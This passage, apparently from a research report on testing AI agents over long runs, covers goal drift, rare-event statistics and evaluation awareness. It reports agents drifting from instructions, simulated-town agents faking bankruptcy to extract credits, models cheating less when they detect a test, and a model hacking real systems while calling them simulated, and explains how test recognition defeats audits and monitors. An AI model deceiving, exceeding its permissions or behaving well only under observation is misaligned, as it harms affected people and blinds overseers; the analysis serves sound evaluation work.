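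| 1 in 10,000 throughout | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Rises in proportion to the turn number | 0.1% | 8.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Zero up to turn 50, then 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.5% | 9.1% |

The first three systems misbehave in the same share of ten-turn runs. An evaluator could tell them apart only by when the incidents occur, and at one incident per 1,000 runs, that would take many thousands of runs. The last system misbehaves only after turn 50, so ten-turn runs will never show its misbehaviour.

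If the hazard (the chance of misbehaviour per turn) is constant, the upper limit that clean runs place on it depends only on their total number of turns. Thirty clean runs of 1,000 turns and 3,000 clean runs of 10 turns both give a limit of 1 in 10,000 per turn, or a 9.5% chance of misbehaviour over 1,000 turns. The long runs support the 9.5% figure directly because they cover all 1,000 turns, while the short runs support it only if the hazard stays the same after turn 10.

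An evaluator can check whether the hazard rises during a run by recording the turn at which each incident happens, but this takes several incidents. Suppose 300 runs of 100 turns produce five incidents, all in the second half of their runs. If the hazard were constant, all five would fall there only about 3% of the time. With only two incidents, both would fall there a quarter of the time.

### Agents that drift from their goals

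Drift, a gradual departure from instructions, is one reason a hazard can rise. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received emails and news articles arguing for profit, but were never ordered to change their goal. The drift score was how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the goal. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in such stocks without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

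To test the effect of length, Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a target, then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, each representing one quarter of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. By the 3/n rule, its average rate across those conditions could still have been as high as 1.25%.

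In the hardest conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a few stocks it should have sold. All the models tended to drift more by failing to act than by acting wrongly, so a monitor that checked only for forbidden purchases would have missed much of the drift.

Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, so the amount of text was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. An evaluator who lengthens a test with filler may therefore miss drift that an equally long series of real decisions would cause.

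Newer models do much better on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each experiment only ten times, though, and even ten perfectly clean runs are compatible with a rate of 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, because it is slightly too high for small n.)

The newer models often stopped behaving well when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. In the test with a temporary goal, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps if the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps. When it had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the decisions were simpler,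 but each model had only five runs.

Evaluators can test late behaviour without a full-length run by starting from a prepared history, but this measures the risk only once the history already contains misbehaviour. If a model continues a bad history half the time but produces one by itself in only 1 run in 1,000, the overall rate is 1 in 2,000. The rate could be much higher where agents from different developers hand work to one another.

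*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, and describes drift that speeds up over time. These results come from simulated workflows that imitate how models such as GPT-4 might behave. In the investment experiments, by contrast, real models made the decisions in a simulated market. Rath's figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of when real agents begin to drift.

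Such evidence is scarce. When Chen and colleagues first collected 1,419 papers on long-running agents, only ten were about theories of failure, reliability or oversight.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI, 2026) reports one of the longest experiments with real models. The researchers ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, could vote on new laws, and were told not to steal, fight, burn buildings or deceive. They could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents. In four of the towns, a single model controlled all the agents, with a different model for each town. The fifth town had a mixture of the four models.

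| Model | Crimes over time | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rose steadily | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rose fast until every agent had died, within four days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Few | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 | 12 |

The steady rise in the Gemini town is roughly what a constant hazard would produce. Crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because seven of the ten agents died, leaving fewer to commit crimes. This is simpler than the explanations Akkil and colleagues suggest, which are that the agents developed some restraint or that the behaviour had run its course.

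The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless others sent some, while the town's ledger showed that the agent still had credits. An evaluator who counted only thefts, assaults and arson would have recorded no misbehaviour in 15 days. The 3/n limit covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor counts.

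Long records also produce many false alarms. An AI judge flagged 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town. Checks against the ledger and activity logs confirmed 12, ruled out 7 and left 9 unresolved. This problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000 and the behaviour occurs in 1 run in 10,000, there are about ten false alarms for every real case.

The study is weak evidence for comparing the models. The published figures come from one representative run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues ran each several times and saw the same broad pattern. They used cheaper models to save money, and they did not vary the number of agents or their roles. The ten agents in a town also influence one another, so their results are closer to one independent observation than to ten. Agents using Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own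 town but in 0.4% in the mixed town, which had three of them.

### Safeguards in long chats with users

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, the chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. A test that ended after the first mention of suicide would have recorded a safe response. OpenAI's statement appears in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a press report on a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

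Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that responses falling short of the company's standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability above 95% in longer, more difficult conversations. The news site Aigazine describes an OpenAI chart on which an August version of GPT-5 became less safe as chats got longer, while the October version stayed near 100%. Separating results by length is useful because most chats are short, so an overall average could hide a decline in the long ones.

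The meaning of 95% depends on whether OpenAI counted conversations or individual replies. If 95% of long conversations are free of unsafe replies, one in twenty contains at least one. If instead 95% of individual replies are safe and errors are independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

A conversation can also become dangerous even if the model has not weakened, because a user's messages may be alarming only when read together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes, including summaries of safety-related context, meant to help the model notice risks that emerge over time. A test of whether a model notices such risks must give both the model and the person or program scoring it the earlier messages as well as the last one.

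In July 2026, OpenAI reported unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations had missed the behaviour, which appeared during limited, monitored use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This is better evidence than a simulation that ordinary tests can miss problems in long runs, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

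### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Replaying real conversations is one way to reach late turns without generating all the earlier ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's latest reply and had a new model write a replacement. They used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the typical pre-release prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

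Some errors were much larger. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT service in how the software generates replies and how tools behave.

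Replay is also likely to miss failures that are too rare for its sample size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

For slow drift, the bigger weakness is that an older model wrote the earlier replies, so a problem that builds up from the new model's own replies has no chance to develop. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary tests. That is reassuring about average rates in ordinary chats, but it is little evidence about agents that work for days.

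Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common, then correct the measured rate for that change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. They then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times as likely as it was originally, the original rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

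With this technique, called importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many, and 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. But the estimate will be too low if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harm the original would. Each sample's weight is also a product over every word piece, so in long runs a few samples with very large weights can dominate the result. Small changes in the wording of a request moved the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk from another.

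Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated the risk of harmful answers from a small set of requests to a much larger one. For each request they measured the chance p of a harmful answer, which they could do even when p was too small for one to appear. As the number of requests grows, so does the largest p, and its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase. For example, if the largest p is 1 in 100 million among 100 requests and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, its negative base-10 logarithm has halved from 8 to 4. A test of those 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but the forecast for the largest p is 1 in 100 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 among 100,000.

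When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Overall, they underestimated the risk in 34% of their forecasts of the worst request, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Each forecast relies on only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate. It also assumes that later requests resemble the earlier ones, which fails if users learn what works or start using the model for something new. They extrapolated to more requests, not longer runs, so their results do not justify predicting behaviour at turn 1,000 from the first ten turns.

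When misbehaviour comes in degrees, evaluators can estimate the rate of extreme cases step by step. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, searched near them for prompts that produced worse responses, and repeated the process. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second and a tenth of those pass the third, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they studied runaway and repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that their results do not estimate how often these behaviours happen in real use.

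An evaluator could apply the same idea to drift. After 100 runs of 50 turns, the evaluator would take the ten that had drifted furthest and continue each one ten times. If 10 of the 100 continuations ended in serious misbehaviour, the estimated rate would be 1%, because 10% of the runs were continued and 10% of the continuations ended in serious misbehaviour. This method would miss any misbehaviour that starts suddenly in a run that had looked fine.

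### Whether early turns predict late conduct

Long runs would be less necessary if the first few turns predicted later behaviour. The differences between the simulated towns were visible within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues think early warning is a realistic aim. But they noticed the pattern afterwards and did not use it to forecast a new run. A week is also nearly half the experiment, and by then every agent in the Grok town was dead. In the mixed town, extrapolating the early crime rate would have predicted far more crime than there was.

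Early turns are a good guide to later behaviour only if the later situation is similar or the misbehaviour starts with small signs. The newer models that followed their goals for 30 steps often failed to recover when given a bad history, and ChatGPT's first answer to a distressed user could be correct even when a later one was not.

An evaluator has to run some tests to full length to find out whether early signs predict later misbehaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 full-length runs show a warning sign in the first ten turns, such as a small unauthorised purchase. If 20 of those 100 later end in serious misbehaviour, compared with 5 of the other 900, then continuing only the flagged runs would catch 20 of the 25 cases with a tenth as many long runs. The evaluator would need to check the sign again on each new model, because a new model might misbehave without showing it first.

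Early signs won't help if the misbehaviour depends on something that happens late, such as finding a password on the fifth day. If agents will work for a week at a time in real use, some test runs must also last a week or start from saved copies of runs that did.

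## Why longer tests may fail to separate aligned from deceptive systems

A week-long test can reveal a late failure only if the system acts in the test as it would in real use. A deceptive system that recognises the test may behave well all week. If it takes each action with the same probability as an aligned system would, every turn has a likelihood ratio of 1, so extra turns cannot help distinguish the two.

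Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes this limit in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. A test produces a record, which may be a full transcript or only a score. If two systems are equally likely to produce any given record, no rule for reading the records can tell them apart, even if the systems would act differently in situations the test never creates. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on any signal that correlates with being tested, including signals that only sometimes reveal the test.

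To show that such systems are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when its prompts openly signalled a test but behaved differently when they only implied one. However, the limit holds in full only for a system that detects every test. A system that sometimes fails to detect a test will sometimes behave as it would outside one, and a longer test may catch this. A longer test can also reach conditions in which the system acts differently even though it has detected the test.

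### A race between slipping and recognising the test

Suppose a deceptive system starts a run without realising that it is a test. On each turn it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something revealing and a 1 in 100 chance of recognising the test. Once it recognises the test, it behaves perfectly until the run ends, so the evaluator catches it only if the revealing act comes first. If r is the chance of a revealing act per turn and c is the chance of recognition, the chance of catching the system within n turns is

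r / (r + c) × [1 − (1 − r − c)ⁿ].

The fraction r / (r + c) is the chance that the revealing act happens first, which is 1 in 11 here. The part in square brackets is the chance that either event has happened by turn n. A 1,000-turn run catches the system about 9% of the time, and an endless run would do no better. A 100-turn run catches it 6% of the time, so ten fresh runs of that length catch it at least once about 47% of the time.

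| How the evaluator uses 1,000 turns | System never recognises tests | Recognition 1 in 1,000 per turn | Recognition 1 in 100 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 1,000 turns | 63% | 43% | 9% |
| Ten runs of 100 turns | 63% | 61% | 47% |
| A hundred runs of 10 turns | 63% | 63% | 62% |

A clean result from the single long run is therefore weak evidence. An aligned system always passes and this deceptive one passes 91% of the time, so a pass provides only 0.4 decibans of evidence. If one system in ten were deceptive, a clean long run would lower the probability that the tested system is deceptive from 10% to 9.2%, while ten clean short runs would lower it to 5.6%.

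The result reverses if the misconduct needs a long build-up. If the system can do nothing revealing in the first 200 turns, perhaps because it has not yet found the password it would misuse, ten 100-turn runs never detect it. The 1,000-turn run does, but only 1.2% of the time, because the system has usually recognised the test before turn 200. Making the test realistic enough to cut the chance of recognition to 1 in 1,000 per turn would raise the long run's detection rate to 33%.

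Short runs also lose their advantage if they all share the same giveaway. In the model, this advantage depends on each fresh run giving the system a new chance to miss the signs, but a system that recognises the opening message will recognise it every time. Willison (2025) quotes a likely case from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with it. Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes because Haiku 4.5 often said that the scenarios looked like tests. The suite had many variants of only three basic stories, so Anthropic expected Haiku 4.5 to recognise the other variants too, even when it didn't say so.

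### How well models recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live service, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is how often a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

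The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older models. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the lowest and highest results correspond to d′ values of 1.0 and 1.7.

By the square-root rule, quadrupling the number of independent clues in a transcript would double d′, for example from 1.0 to 2.0, which would raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92. Long tests would then be easier to recognize as tests than short ones. This is only a prediction, because Li and colleagues did not report results by length. They cite an earlier benchmark on which the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. Agents' transcripts tend to be longer than chats, but they also contain tools and files that may look artificial, so length may not explain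 the higher score.

An evaluator could test the effect of length by cutting the same runs off after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns and asking separate copies of the model to label each piece as a test or real. The comparison would need to include real runs, because otherwise a model that called every long run a test would appear to get better at recognising tests as length increased.

Asking a model whether it is being tested also overstates how often it would notice unprompted, so *EvalDetectBench* treats its results as an upper limit. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Reading a model's reasoning gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs, while models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned it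 in fewer than 1%.

Models have mentioned tests more often as their training progressed. According to Li and colleagues, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of another model. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than its earlier models did. None of these figures measures whether a model becomes more likely to recognise a test as a run gets longer.

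### Whether recognition changes conduct

Whether a system slips before it recognises a test matters only if systems behave better after recognising one, and the evidence for this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

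One recent model does seem to cheat less when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which two Claude models were given a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models grew from 23 percentage points to 46, so a test that both models recognise could greatly exaggerate how much the newer one has improved. peralice calls the work very tentative, and being told about a test may affect a model differently from working it out.

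Anthropic looks for the same link inside its models. An AI investigator with access to a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little detail on how the choices changed. The audit understated the model's misconduct if awareness made the model behave better, and overstated it if awareness made the model more reckless.

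Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI points out that a model may identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the evaluator wants obedience, and so follow a dangerous instruction it was supposed to refuse. In such cases, recognising the test causes a failure that the evaluator can see.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an opinion on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. OpenAI published its findings for a recent model, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

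### Automated audits over many turns

A test with fixed questions cannot include follow-ups to a suspicious answer, so developers increasingly use an AI auditor that can ask them. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, gives the auditor a short description of a scenario. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls over many turns, and a judge model then scores the transcript. The current version comes with more than 170 scenarios, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes. The first audits, of 14 leading models, found deception and unprompted whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

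The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which could be especially useful for misconduct that needs a long build-up. If the target recognises the test at turn 220, the auditor can go back to turn 200 and try again to elicit the misconduct without repeating the first 200 turns. This doesn't help if the target had already recognised the test by turn 200.

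More turns also give the auditor more chances to write something unnatural. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to fix this with a tool that writes more lifelike user messages. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but full transcripts did not. The researchers found that the bigger problems were the harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations. An evaluator who checks realism one message at a time would miss the unnatural structure.

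Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits more realistic. In a later experiment on coding tasks, Anthropic's research fellows supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The realism win rate, a measure of how often an audit passes for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. The models may cheat just as often in real use, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise for the improvement to matter. Audits nearly indistinguishable from real use would help to show which explanation is right.

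These experiments varied the realism of the audit but not its length. To measure the effect of extra turns, an evaluator would have to run the same scenarios at several lengths, such as 5, 50 and 500 turns, and record at each length both misconduct and whether the model recognized the test.

### When models took the real internet for a test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence about much longer runs. In it, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

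In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter the company's database. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models'.

The earlier audits had missed the length of the run, and Anthropic had also never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. But follow-up experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript show that the same model could give very different results in short and long tests.

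| What Anthropic measured | With little or no preceding activity | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evidence the model judged to come from a real system | 79%, when it saw each piece separately | 1%, in its own reasoning during the run |
| Share of replays in which it stopped after a reminder to attack only permitted targets | 90%, when the reminder came immediately before its next action | 40%, when the reminder came three turns earlier |
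| Share of answers admitting a possible real-world effect | About 88%, soon after it chose its plan | About 15% by action 250, and later close to zero |

A short quiz about the evidence would have shown that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, and a one-turn test would have shown that it usually obeyed reminders. Both findings would have been correct, but they would have been poor predictors of how it behaved hours into a task. The model tended to continue what it was already doing, like agents that drift from their goals.

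The decline in the last row of the table comes from a single transcript, and it wasn't steady. The share of answers admitting a possible effect fell to almost zero when software first condensed the model's history, then jumped back to about 40% the second time. The accumulated text clearly affected the answers, but one transcript cannot show how length affects such beliefs in general.

Unlike the system in the two-event model, Mythos 5 behaved badly while saying that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief. Anthropic replayed the run from one decision point with clearer signs that the target was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the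 permitted environment about 45% of the time. When a message told it outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to publishing the package.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model also correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake.

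This is another form of the likelihood-ratio problem. Suppose one model does harm only in simulations, while another concludes that real systems are simulated whenever that conclusion lets it finish a task. The two may act identically in a simulation, so longer simulated runs will not separate them. The original incident could separate them because it involved real systems. Evaluators cannot let a model attack real companies as a test, but they can replay a real transcript with altered evidence, as Anthropic did. However, the transcript may already contain misconduct for the model to continue.

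Anthropic is now extending its audits to runs of thousands of turns and to tasks that are impossible as specified. It has also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Evidence from inside the model

To tell apart two systems that behave identically, an evaluator needs evidence beyond their behaviour. Written reasoning is the easiest to obtain, but it can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for audits that look beyond that reasoning.

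Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the numbers inside a model whether the model is processing a test or real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B classified existing deception tests as tests. An evaluator could use such a probe to reject unrealistic scenarios before spending hours on them.

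These probes detect awareness of a test, which an aligned model may also have, so an evaluator needs a signal that differs between aligned and deceptive systems. Suppose a probe raises an alarm for 60% of deceptive systems and 10% of aligned ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of deception, or 7.8 decibans, even if both kinds of system behave identically. But if deception is rare, most alarms will be false.

 

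Those two rates are also hard to measure, because evaluators need systems they already know are deceptive, and in practice researchers have to create these through training. A probe that works on such models may fail on one that became deceptive in another way.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity, not just read it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave in tests as it did with real users. In the two-event model, cutting the chance of recognition from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 per turn raises a 1,000-turn run's chance of success from 9% to 43%, which lengthening the run could not do. But the adjustment might also cause misconduct that the unaltered model would never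 show, so the evaluator should also try it on a model known to be aligned. The adjustment also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

The Mythos 5 investigation shows how uncertain internal evidence can be. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. Of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, 44 had translations suggesting the environment was real. In follow-up questioning, 103 of the 2,430 answers that described the model's actions as harmless had translations suggesting the model was making excuses. But the translations can include made-up content, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the argument the model was writing at the time. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their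 own and trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to questions more.

A probe that misclassifies ordinary caution as deception may raise a false alarm on every cautious turn, so longer runs do little to reduce uncertainty about whether a model is deceptive. Checking the probe on many different models, including some known to be aligned, would do more to expose the error.

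## Dividing a fixed budget between many short runs and few long ones

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 turns can spend them on one run, on ten runs of 100 turns or on a hundred runs of ten. Short runs give a deceptive system more chances to slip before it recognises the test, but they never reach misconduct that takes 200 turns to develop. The best split therefore depends on the test, and the evaluator can work it out in this order:

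1. Name the difference to detect, such as 75% correct steps instead of 70%, or misuse of a password in more than 1% of runs.
2. Decide whether a short run could show it. If the password appears only on the fifth day, every run has to last at least that long.
3. Pilot a few long runs to see when events happen and what a run costs.
4. Estimate how much results vary between runs and within them.
5. Use those estimates and the costs to choose the length and number of runs.
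6. Write down, before the main test, when each run will end and when testing will stop.

A single pilot run is not enough. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some repeated runs but not in others. If the evaluator uses the pilot to adjust prompts or settings, the pilot's results should not count towards the final score. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in measuring capabilities.

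### Why 1,000 turns are not 1,000 observations

Turns in the same run share a history, so an agent that misreads its instructions at turn 3 may repeat the mistake at turns 4 and 40. The later turns then provide little new evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variance in turn scores that comes from differences between runs. When ρ is 0, turns from one run are no more alike than turns from different runs, and when it is 1, every turn in a run gets the same score, so the whole run provides no more evidence than a single turn.

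The variance of the sum of m turns contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. With independent turns there would be only the m variances. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by the design effect:

**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.1, ten runs of 100 turns have a design effect of 10.9, so the 1,000 turns are equivalent to about 92 independent turns. The same 1,000 turns are equivalent to about 526 independent turns when split into a hundred runs of ten, and to about ten when used in a single run. No run can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent turns, however long it lasts.

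The formula assumes that any two turns in a run are equally alike. Neighbouring turns are probably more alike than distant ones, so a ρ measured in short runs would make long runs look less informative than they are. This is one reason to use long runs in the pilot.

The same formula applies to repeated answers to one prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

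The design effect should not be applied when two models answer the same prompts, because differences between prompts then largely cancel.

### Choosing the length of a run

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because adding a clinic costs more than adding a patient. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a rule for the best number of patients per clinic. For runs and turns, it becomes:

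best m = √[(cost of starting a run / cost of a turn) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If preparing and starting a run costs $20, each turn costs $0.20 and ρ is 0.1, the best length is √(100 × 9), or 30 turns. The table shows what $2,600 would buy at this and other lengths.

| Turns per run | Runs | Total turns | Equivalent independent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 118 | 1,180 | 621 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 769 |
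| 100 | 65 | 6,500 | 596 |
| 300 | 32 | 9,600 | 311 |

Runs of 10 or 100 turns lose only about a fifth of the information, so the evaluator does not need to find the exact best length. But the rule treats every turn as equally useful. If the event cannot happen before turn 200, 30-turn runs cannot detect it, and the evaluator must choose a length above 200.

Suppose the evaluator estimates ρ from a pilot of eight 50-turn runs, marking each turn right or wrong. The variance within runs is 0.18, and the variance of the eight run averages is 0.0236. Chance variation within runs contributes 0.18/50, or 0.0036, to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.02 for real differences between runs. So ρ is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18), or 0.1.

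Eight runs are too few to measure ρ well. If run averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for ρ is about 0.04 to 0.34. The best length could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 49 turns, but choosing 30 would lose at most about 6% of the available information if the best length were 14 or 49.

The number of runs is much less certain. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 independent turns per system. With 30-turn runs, that means about 163 runs if ρ is 0.1, 90 if it is 0.04 and 450 if it is 0.34. As a partial remedy, Rutterford and colleagues describe estimating ρ again during the main trial and adjusting the sample size. They caution that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes stable. An evaluator planning this should include it in the stopping rule, along with any sequential test.

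### Runs that end before anything happens

When a run reaches its limit without misconduct, the evaluator knows only that any misconduct would have come later. Statisticians call such a run censored. METR's failed human attempts are censored in the same way.

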